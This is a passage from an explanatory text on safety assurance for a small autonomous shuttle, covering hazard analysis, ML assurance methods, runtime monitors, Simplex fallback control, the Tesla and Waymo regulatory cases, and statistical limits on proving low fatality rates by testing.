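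The engineers try to move scenarios out of areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how to do this with a simulator. If the software generates a layout in which the vehicle breaks a safety limit, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 because the engineers now know about it. It moves to area 1 once they have dealt with it and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, the shuttle's engineers might find that it fails to detect people who step out from behind a glass bus shelter, lower its speed there to 4 m/s, and test again.

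Counting scenarios is a poor way to measure progress, because one hazardous scenario that occurs every evening can matter more than a hundred that occur once a decade. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, regardless of risk.

Triggering conditions also tend to occur together. Suppose it rains for 10% of the shuttle's operating hours, and 5% of all the pedestrians it encounters are under umbrellas that hide their outline. If rain and umbrellas were independent, 0.5% of encounters would involve both. But people mostly use umbrellas when it rains, so the true figure is close to 5%, nearly ten times as high.

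### From a hazard to a measurable requirement

Suppose the analysis has led to the requirement that the shuttle detect a pedestrian at 30 m in rain. Engineers can't program that directly into a learned detector, so they have to express it through measurements, data and tests. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for this with six stages: scoping, requirements, data management, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage also produces part of the argument for the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a learned pedestrian detector for emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full process.

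In the scoping stage, the engineers state what the component must do without mentioning machine learning. For example, when a person on or near the path is 30 m away, in rain of up to 7.6 mm per hour, the detector shall identify that person in the correct position. The engineers also consider the rest of the shuttle, because the detector may not need to be as reliable if a laser rangefinder makes the shuttle brake for anything solid.

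They then turn this into *performance* requirements, which cover how accurate the output must be, and *robustness* requirements, which cover how well it must hold up when conditions vary. In examples from Hawkins and colleagues, a detector must locate a feature to within 5 pixels and identify whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must also work throughout the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

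The engineers need to check what such figures mean on the road. If the shuttle's camera is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60°, a 1.7 m adult at 30 m is about 94 pixels tall and a 1 m child about 55. An error of 5 pixels at that distance is about 9 cm, which is small enough for the system to tell whether someone is standing on the kerb.

The detection requirement should apply to whole encounters with people instead of single images. If a detector finds a person in 93% of images and its misses are independent, it will miss someone in three images in a row only about once in 2,900 times. But images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same coat in the same rain, so the detector may well miss that person in all three.

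The wording of a requirement can also cause problems. Another example requires that no box the detector draws be more than 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If the shuttle judges distance from the height of the box, a box that is 10% too tall makes a pedestrian 30 m away appear to be at 27 m, which is a safe error. But the requirement sets no minimum size, so a box half the correct height would also comply, and the shuttle would place the same pedestrian 60 m away.

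AMLAS has a validation step that should catch this. Experts review the requirements, or engineers simulate a component that meets them exactly and check whether the vehicle is safe.

### What the requirement demands of the data

Because the detector learns from examples, AMLAS calls for data requirements of four kinds, which for the shuttle could be:

| Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Images come from cameras at the shuttle's own height and angle, with rain on the lens cover |
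| Completeness | Images cover all distances up to 35 m, three levels of rain, four kinds of light and six kinds of pedestrian, including children, wheelchair users and people under umbrellas |
| Accuracy | Each label marks the part of the person closest to the road, even if something hides the rest |
| Balance | Rare combinations, such as a wheelchair user in heavy rain at dusk, have enough examples |

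The distances go down to zero because of the "stopped too soon" row in the brake table. A detector trained only on people 30 m away might stop detecting them as the shuttle got closer.

The completeness requirement alone creates 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 combinations of rain, light and pedestrian. At 500 encounters for each, the engineers need 36,000. They can't use 500 images of one person crossing the road, because those show only one set of clothes and one spell of rain. If a test vehicle meets 60 pedestrians an hour and it rains 6% of the time, collecting 36,000 encounters in rain takes 10,000 hours, or well over a year of driving day and night. Even then, the rare combinations would have too few examples.

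The engineers will probably have to stage some encounters with actors and simulate others. Hawkins and colleagues advise recording the simulator's settings and warn that the simulator may need its own approval. Simulated rain that looks realistic to a person may affect the detector differently from real rain.

Labels also matter. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which three eye specialists labelled images. When the specialists settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote, the same model made 30% fewer errors. They also describe a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data were 93.6% male. Its high overall accuracy gave little assurance about how well it would work for women.

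### Training, verification and deployment

The engineers divide the data into three sets. They use the development data to train the detector and the internal test data to check it during development. They save the verification data for a separate check of the finished model. All the images of one encounter should go into the same set, or the detector will be verified on nearly the same images it was trained on.

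If verification shows that the detector misses wheelchair users at dusk, the engineers may need more data, a different model or a narrower operating limit. They then install the detector in the shuttle and test it again. They can't show that the brakes act within 0.5 s by testing the model alone, because the delay also depends on the shuttle's computer.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers many of the same topics for road vehicles and connects them to the other ISO standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned battery monitor, first separates the parts that ISO 26262 can still cover from those that need ISO/PAS 8800.

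The document also covers operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists runtime monitoring and learning from real-world data among its activities, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that the document recommends deriving requirements partly from weaknesses found in use. If the shuttle brakes late for someone carrying a mattress, the engineers should retrain the detector and also add such cases to the data requirements.

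Neither method supplies the risk target. AMLAS takes acceptable risk as an input. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the target for the whole vehicle has already been converted into error rates for the AI component, but that this has not been done for Level 3 systems. The shuttle's engineers have the same problem, because a rule that the shuttle be no riskier than a human driver doesn't specify how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

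### Where the methods fall short

No one can write a complete specification of a pedestrian. People push prams, lie in the road, ride on each other's shoulders and carry things larger than themselves. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they write down a "semantic gap". More data can narrow it, but no data set covers every case. This is another reason to have the shuttle brake for any solid object, whether or not the detector recognises it.

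STPA can also miss mistakes made before the shuttle runs. *UniSTPA* (2025) observes that analysts mostly apply it to systems in operation, leaving out data collection and training, and treat the learned model as a single black box. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes an extended version that also covers development. In a comparison by the researchers who developed it, this version found hazards that ordinary STPA missed but took longer. For a single detector, AMLAS may cover the same mistakes more easily.

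Other hazards arise when software hands a decision to a person. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, consider a hypothetical AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If its recommendations keep changing or take too long to understand, controllers may start ignoring them, including the good ones. Controllers may also accept recommendations without understanding them, and analysing the software alone would reveal neither problem.

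The shuttle has a similar hand-over. Suppose it stops for a tarpaulin and requests confirmation from a remote operator that it can drive around the obstacle. An operator who has approved a hundred such requests may approve the next one without noticing a child behind the tarpaulin. STPA treats people as controllers too, so the engineers can analyse the operator's "proceed" command in the same way as "brake". They should also count how often the shuttle sends these requests.

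Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command "provably complete", but this applies only to the types, so an analyst can consider all four and still miss a specific hazard.

To estimate how many hazards they have missed, engineers can borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. In the collision avoidance study, STPA found 13 of the 21 hazards that FMEA found, or 62%. STPA found 22 hazards in all, so if it found 62% of all hazards, the total is about 36. The two methods together found 30, so both probably missed the same five or six. The true total may well be higher, because hazards that are obvious to one analyst tend to be obvious to the other.

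The shuttle's company could do the same with two teams that work separately and compare their lists only at the end. If the lists barely overlap, there are probably many more hazards to find, and the teams should keep looking before anyone boards the shuttle.

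## Enforcing the limits during operation

A written limit on rainfall protects people only if a person or a machine compares it with the actual rain and acts on the result. Engineers can arrange this in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Mechanism | On the shuttle | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Staff must check the route for leaves | Someone skips the check |
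| Refusal to start | The shuttle stays put if a door is open | Conditions change after departure |
| Geofence or speed cap | The software keeps to the mapped route and below 8 m/s | The map lacks today's roadworks |
| Runtime monitor | The shuttle slows when its detection range drops | The monitor misses the change |
| Simple controller that takes over | A separate computer brakes if the main one doesn't | Its own sensors miss the obstacle |

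Most systems need several of these, because each limit suits a different one.

### Instructions, and the dispute over Tesla

Instructions are cheap and may be the only practical way to enforce some limits, such as the one on leaves, but they work only if people follow them.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla had told drivers to use the steering function on highways without crossings, but it also worked on highways with them. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

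The other five manufacturers replied, but in 2020 the NTSB complained that Tesla still had not. Tesla had, however, explained its position to investigators after a similar fatal crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. It argued that operating limits did not apply to driver-assistance systems because the driver decides where to use them.

The NTSB had the better case, although this argument has some merit. A driver can notice ice or a confused pedestrian that no map shows, and a system that switches itself off at a boundary may hand back control at a bad moment. But the NTSB wanted the safeguard because drivers were not supervising well. A car with a map can often detect whether it is on a highway with crossings, and keeping the system from switching on is much less abrupt than switching it off.

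In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The recall update added warnings and checks on the driver's attention, but it did not restrict the steering function to the highways it was intended for. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update four months later, after some updated cars had crashed.

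Europe is now debating a newer Tesla system, which also drives on city streets under supervision. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the Netherlands gave it preliminary approval in April 2026 and nearly a dozen countries followed. Tesla changed its European name from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving because regulators were concerned about the old one. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister backed fast approval across the EU.

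The European Commission still wants safety-related changes before the EU approves Tesla's assisted driving system, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. EU countries discussed the system at two meetings without voting. They may vote on 15 December, according to *EU approval of Tesla Assisted Driving (formerly Tesla FSD)* (2026) by ETSC, a European road safety group. Matta's *Tesla FSD* reported on 4 December that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, hopes for approval that month.

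Tesla intends the new system for many more kinds of road, so a limit by road type would exclude fewer roads, and safety depends even more on the driver paying attention. A new name may help drivers understand their role, but it is still only an instruction. The shuttle has no driver, so its makers cannot use Tesla's argument.

### Refusing to start, geofences and speed caps

The shuttle can test its brakes, sensors and doors before it leaves a stop. Engineers can make these checks strict because a false alarm at a stop only delays the shuttle, whereas the same alarm on the road could make it brake in traffic. The depot can also require a staff member to confirm the leaf inspection before the software will start, which enforces the inspection a little better than an instruction alone.

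A *geofence* is a boundary on a digital map that the software treats as impassable. The software has to allow for braking distance and for errors in the vehicle's estimated position. If a shuttle needs 20 m to stop and its estimated position may be off by 3 m, it must start braking at least 23 m before the boundary. A speed cap works best in the motor controller, where a mistake in the driving software can't override it.

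California DMV rules require a manufacturer to get a permit before deploying autonomous vehicles on public roads, and to apply separately to change the permitted operating conditions. Emergency officials can order a company to make its vehicles leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company whose vehicles break the restriction may have its permit suspended, according to Automotive Fleet.

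At 8 m/s the shuttle covers 960 m in two minutes, which is enough to leave a small zone if the road ahead is clear. If the fire is ahead, the shuttle has to turn round or reverse, and its engineers may not have designed it to do either.

### What a runtime monitor does

Geofences work for things that stay where the map puts them. Rain, failing sensors and fallen branches need a runtime monitor.

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, proposes giving such a monitor two models. The *safety model* contains the assumptions and limits from the safety case, and the *self model* describes how each part of the system should behave. For example, if a sensor should send 20 readings a second but sends only 10, the system can identify it as faulty, then ignore it or notify an operator. Wrong readings sent at the correct rate are harder to detect, although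 the self model may help if it also describes the kind of data to expect.

Their monitor only detects that the system has left the approved conditions or is about to. It cannot approve the system for new ones. Suppose the shuttle's stops are 1 km apart, so it needs at most about two minutes to reach the next one. If the monitor warns at 5 mm of rain per hour and the limit is 7.6, the shuttle can reach a stop before the limit unless the rain increases by more than about 1.2 mm per hour every minute. A cloudburst can exceed that rate, so the shuttle also needs a response for heavy rain between stops.

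### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A thermometer can check the temperature limit, but no instrument measures whether a camera image resembles the obstacle detector's training images. Engineers can add a second program that scores how unfamiliar each image is. One method compresses and reconstructs each image with a model trained on familiar scenes. If the reconstruction is poor, the scene is probably unusual. Other methods use the detector's confidence, or the distance between its internal numbers for the new image and those for the training images.

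Whatever the method, someone has to choose a threshold. Researchers often set it so that 95% of familiar images pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones wrongly pass. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used this test on a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. With the network's ordinary confidence score, 34.7% of images from a different collection passed as familiar. Their method, which rescales the network's scores and slightly alters each image before scoring it, cut this to 4.3%.

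That is a big improvement, but wrongly rejecting 5% of familiar images would still be a serious problem on the road. If the shuttle checks ten images a second, it would get a false warning every two seconds on average. Even a detector that wrongly rejected only one familiar image in a thousand would give a false warning every 100 seconds.

The shuttle could wait for five rejected images in a row. If the errors were independent, a 5% error rate would cause about one false alarm in 90 hours. But successive images resemble each other, so false alarms would be much more frequent. Waiting for five images also takes half a second, in which the shuttle travels another 4 m.

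An input's unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of danger. A bus with a new advertisement may get a high out-of-distribution score despite being harmless, while the obstacle detector may miss a pedestrian in grey on a wet evening who looks much like the training images. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in some general settings no algorithm can learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar input. Out-of-distribution detectors are therefore useful as an extra warning, but the shuttle should not depend on one as its only protection.

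### How many false alarms to accept

A more sensitive monitor catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the shuttle runs for 10,000 hours and leaves its operating limits 100 times. It stops at every alarm, and the engineers can choose between two settings for the monitor.

| | Cautious about stopping | Quick to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Real exits caught | 95 | 99 |
| Real exits missed | 5 | 1 |
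| False alarms | 1,000 (one per 10 hours) | 5,000 (one per 2 hours) |
| Total stops | 1,095 | 5,099 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 9% | 2% |

Most stops are unjustified under both settings because real exits happen only once per 100 hours. If trips last 12.5 minutes, the first setting causes a false stop about once in 48 trips and the second about once in ten. A remote operator who gets this many false alarms may also stop checking alarms properly.

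The second setting catches four more exits but causes 4,000 more false stops, so it is safer only if a missed exit does, on average, more than 1,000 times as much harm as a false stop. If one in 100 missed exits and one in 50,000 false stops injures someone, the first setting would lead to 0.05 injuries from missed exits and 0.02 from false stops, or 0.07 in total. The second would lead to 0.01 and 0.10, or 0.11 in total, so the more sensitive monitor would make the shuttle more dangerous.

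The engineers can change this result by making the response gentler. If the shuttle slows to 4 m/s at the first alarm and stops only if the alarm continues, false alarms might cause a fifth as many injuries. Provided that slowing down protects people as well as stopping does when an alarm is real, the totals become 0.054 for the first setting and 0.03 for the second, which makes the sensitive monitor safer. The engineers should choose the threshold and the response together.

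### A simple controller that takes over

A monitor inside the main driving software may fail along with it. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), keeps the two separate. A complex controller does the driving, and a much simpler one, which engineers can check thoroughly, is ready to take over. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

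On the shuttle, the complex controller includes the learned detector and the route planner. The simple one only cuts the motor and brakes. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "keep going" or "accelerate".
2. A separate monitor reads the speed, and the distance to the nearest solid object from a laser rangefinder.
3. The monitor calculates the worst position and speed the shuttle could have by the next check if it follows the command.
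4. It calculates whether the simple controller could still stop the shuttle from there.
5. If so, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.
6. The complex controller gets control back only when the shuttle is well inside the safe region, so that control doesn't flick back and forth.

The hard part is the *switching boundary*, the point at which the takeover must happen. The shuttle needs D(v) = 0.5v + v²/4 metres to stop from speed v, or 20 m from 8 m/s. But the boundary can't be 20 m, because the shuttle keeps moving until the next check and may speed up. If T is the time between checks, A is the highest acceleration and e is the largest error in the measured distance, the monitor can let the command through only if the distance d satisfies

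d > vT + AT²/2 + D(v + AT) + e

The first two terms are the distance the shuttle may cover before the next check. The third is the stopping distance from the highest speed it could reach by then. With T = 0.1 s, A = 1 m/s² and e = 1 m, the boundary at 8 m/s is

0.8 + 0.005 + 20.45 + 1 ≈ 22.3 m

The detector works at 30 m, so the complex controller has almost a second to start braking before the simple one takes over. If the complex controller brakes normally, the takeover never happens. If wet leaves reduce the deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the boundary moves out from 22.3 m to 27.7 m, and a monitor that still uses the old value will act too late. The boundary must also be larger for an oncoming cyclist, as on the single-lane stretch.

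An aircraft's speed, height and angle all interact, so one stopping formula isn't enough. Engineers can instead look for a function V of all three that always decreases while the simple controller is flying, much as a ball loses height as it settles in a bowl. If every state with V below some level c is safe, the aircraft stays safe as long as the simple controller takes over while V is below c. Engineers set the switching threshold slightly below c to allow for the time between checks.

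In 2017, the standards body ASTM International turned this idea into F3269, a standard practice for drones, and in 2021 extended it to other aircraft. The standard calls the approach *run-time assurance*. It describes a complex function, an input checker, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The simpler parts get most of the detailed checking. This could help with learned components, since the first aviation standard for them will go no higher than assurance level C.

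The F-16 fighter has a similar system, with the pilot as the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has lost consciousness, the software rolls it upright and pulls up. The engineers made the system wait until almost the last moment, because pilots would have switched it off if it interrupted low flying too often. It has saved more than ten pilots since 2014.

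Simplex has its own limits. The monitor on the shuttle depends on the rangefinder, so the simple controller won't take over for a low kerb or a hole that the laser doesn't detect. The controller also needs a computer and power supply that don't fail together with the main ones. Above all, it needs a safe action to take, which for a slow shuttle on a quiet street is usually to stop.

### When stopping is dangerous

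A fallback should bring the shuttle to a minimal risk condition, but the nearest place to stop may not be the safest. On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane endangers its occupants and the people behind it. Suppose a driver approaching at 30 m/s (108 km/h) first sees the stopped car from 100 m away, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². The driver needs 120 m to stop, so the cars collide at about 56 km/h.

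Failing to stop when necessary can be as bad as stopping unnecessarily. In May 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. According to NHTSA, Waymo did not yet have a full remedy, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps.

A shuttle that stops in front of a fire engine because it does not recognise the flashing lights may keep its own passengers safe but delay the firefighters. According to *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026), NHTSA warned in July 2026 that driverless vehicles had repeatedly interfered with police and other emergency services. Tsipursky argues that regulators should test how vehicles behave in such situations as well as how well they normally drive. Remote operators should also have defined powers, with a record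 of every use.

Engineers therefore need to choose a fallback for each place and each failure. If only the rain limit is exceeded, the shuttle can drive on slowly to the next stop. If the obstacle detector has failed, it should brake where it is, unless it is on a level crossing or in front of the fire station. The engineers could make the shuttle wait to enter those places until there is room on the far side, so that an emergency stop is unlikely to leave it there. They could also let a remote operator move it at walking pace, with the rangefinder and emergency brake still active, if local law allows it.

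The shuttle also has to stay stopped long enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the later violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed a fix, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed.

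### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned freeway construction zones six times, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how it identified closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

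According to Waymo, this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In June, the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, which meant updating their software. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed a car when it might be in one. Waymo also increased the help available from remote staff.

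Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the resumption to late July, perhaps because the return was gradual.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Rivers, 2026; Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

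Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Inside Global Tech notes that the DMV can revoke a permit on such a finding. The DMV chose a narrower measure that still let Waymo carry passengers on ordinary streets. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

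On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has not finished a remedy for it, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

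Waymo points out that the freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Its cars also have a good crash record overall, but that record comes mostly from roads without workers behind cones, and a car that enters a closed lane at speed could kill several of them. Waymo reported 13 entries in the April and May incidents and 11 from October onwards. Without the freeway mileage for each period, it is impossible to tell whether the June update reduced the rate, but the update clearly did not solve the problem. The DMV had good reason to stop relying on the monitor and close the freeways to Waymo.

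The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. More tests with familiar cone layouts would be weak evidence, because the June update had presumably passed such tests too. Waymo would make a stronger case by showing that its cars respond safely when their software cannot determine whether a lane is closed.

The incidents also expose a weakness in the shuttle's design. A rangefinder can make the shuttle brake for anything solid, but cones often stand far enough apart for the shuttle to drive between them without coming close to one. It therefore needs a separate rule that treats a line of cones as a wall. The operator should also get the council's roadworks plans in advance, close those stretches on the map and send someone along the route each morning to look for works missing from the plans.

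## Setting a risk target and testing against it

Any moving shuttle can hurt someone, so its company has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would show that the shuttle stays below that level. The engineers should write down this acceptance criterion before testing, because if they see the results first, they may be tempted to choose a target the shuttle has already met.

### Four kinds of target

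| Criterion | What the company has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Any further precaution would cost far more than the harm it prevents | Gives no number to test against |
| No worse than the existing service | The shuttle harms no more people than the bus it replaces | One bus route has too few accidents for a comparison |
| A careful and competent driver | The shuttle does at least as well as a good driver would | Nobody records the crash rate of good drivers |
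| A fixed rate | For example, less than one death in ten million hours | Takes very long to test |

The first criterion is the one Britain's offshore operators have to meet. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) note in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* that ISO 21448 applies the same idea to the risk that remains. Suppose fitting a second rangefinder to each of five shuttles would cost €100,000 in total and prevent 0.02 deaths over the fleet's lifetime. If the authority values preventing a death at €3 million, the benefit is €60,000. The cost is not far above the benefit, so the company should probably fit the rangefinders. A dangerous shuttle could still meet this criterion if every remaining precaution were very expensive, so the company also needs an upper limit on risk.

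Local records usually contain too few injuries to apply the second criterion reliably. If the old bus injured two people in ten years, its true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 7 injuries per decade. Regional bus statistics are a better basis for comparison. The company should also compare the risk to each group of road users separately, because a shuttle could be safer for its passengers but more dangerous for cyclists.

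The UN rules use the third criterion. One way to apply it is to compare the shuttle with a model of a good driver. If the modelled driver reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road, they stop from 8 m/s in about 14 m. The shuttle needs 20 m, so it would do worse than the driver whenever someone stepped out between 14 and 20 m ahead. With an emergency brake that also decelerated it at 5 m/s², the shuttle would stop in about 10 m.

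In a footnote to Annex II of Regulation 2022/1426, the European Commission suggests an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The Commission did not change Annex II when it amended the regulation in March 2026, so the figure still stands. It isn't binding, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is no higher than in comparable transport.

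A rate per hour favours slow vehicles. At the shuttle's top speed of 28.8 km/h, one death in ten million hours is about 3.5 deaths per billion kilometres, compared with one at 100 km/h. The figure also leaves out injuries, which are much more common.

Aviation regulators expect each kind of catastrophic system failure on a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. They derived this figure from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours, of which roughly a tenth came from aircraft systems. That left one in ten million hours for all systems together, which they divided among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ is a hundred times higher, but it applies to the driving system as a whole rather than to each kind of failure.

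The shuttle's company would do best to combine these criteria. It could use the EU figure as a ceiling, compare the shuttle with a careful driver in each dangerous situation, and keep adding precautions while they are reasonably cheap.

### The rule of three

Suppose deaths happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n hours without a death, engineers look for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

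e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

They can then state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

To show a rate below one in ten million hours, a company therefore needs 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running 12 hours a day, would take 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours, even if the vehicles are as safe as the company hoped.

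A fleet of five shuttles would need about 1,370 years. One year without a death, or 21,900 hours, would show only that the death rate is below about one in 7,300 hours. That limit is more than a thousand times the EU figure.

### The classic limits on testing

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish the low failure rates aviation needs. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand copies of the software running day and night.

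They also considered a shortcut in which engineers would test two separately written programs, each failing once in 100,000 hours, and multiply the failure rates. This would work only if the programs failed independently, but programmers tend to make similar mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing independence at such low failure rates would also take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

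Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking how much a good record tells engineers about the future. If they begin with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and the software then runs for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another m hours without failing is

n/(n + m)

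If a system has run for some period without failure, the chance that it will run for an equally long second period without failure is only one half, judging on that record alone. To be 99% sure that it will run without failure for the next million hours, engineers would need 99 million hours of failure-free operation or strong evidence of another kind.

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that its self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving nonstop at 25 mph. They concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question before release.

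### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo's cars have now driven almost that far, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
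| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. The Waymo figures come from federally required crash reports and include crashes that were another driver's fault.

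About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the analysts raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be about three-quarters instead of 82%. The airbag comparison also gives 82%, but it isn't corrected because nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported. Waymo thinks human drivers probably leave more crashes unreported than driverless-car companies do, so the true reduction may be larger.

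The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall. In Austin its overall rate was 4% higher, though on a small sample. The two analyses agree closely on injuries, which is reassuring, but both depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. The IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

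A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. These figures are close, so the better protection that newer cars offer explains very little of the difference.

The evidence on injuries is therefore strong. The percentages imply that Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

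The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. The EU figure is even harder to confirm. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour would take about 30 million hours of driving, even without a death. Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the longest driverless record in the United States, amount to fewer hours than that unless its cars averaged less than about 9 mph.

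Waymo's record also doesn't show whether its cars meet the UN's careful-driver benchmark, because it is measured against all human drivers. Waymo uses a model of an alert, sober driver to test how well its software avoids collisions, but it cannot calculate such drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Earlier researchers were right about testing before release. Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying paying passengers, so it had to decide that the cars were safe enough before it had that evidence. Mileage turned out to be more useful than a focus on deaths would suggest, because injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones. About 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show an injury-crash rate below the human average.

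### New software and new roads

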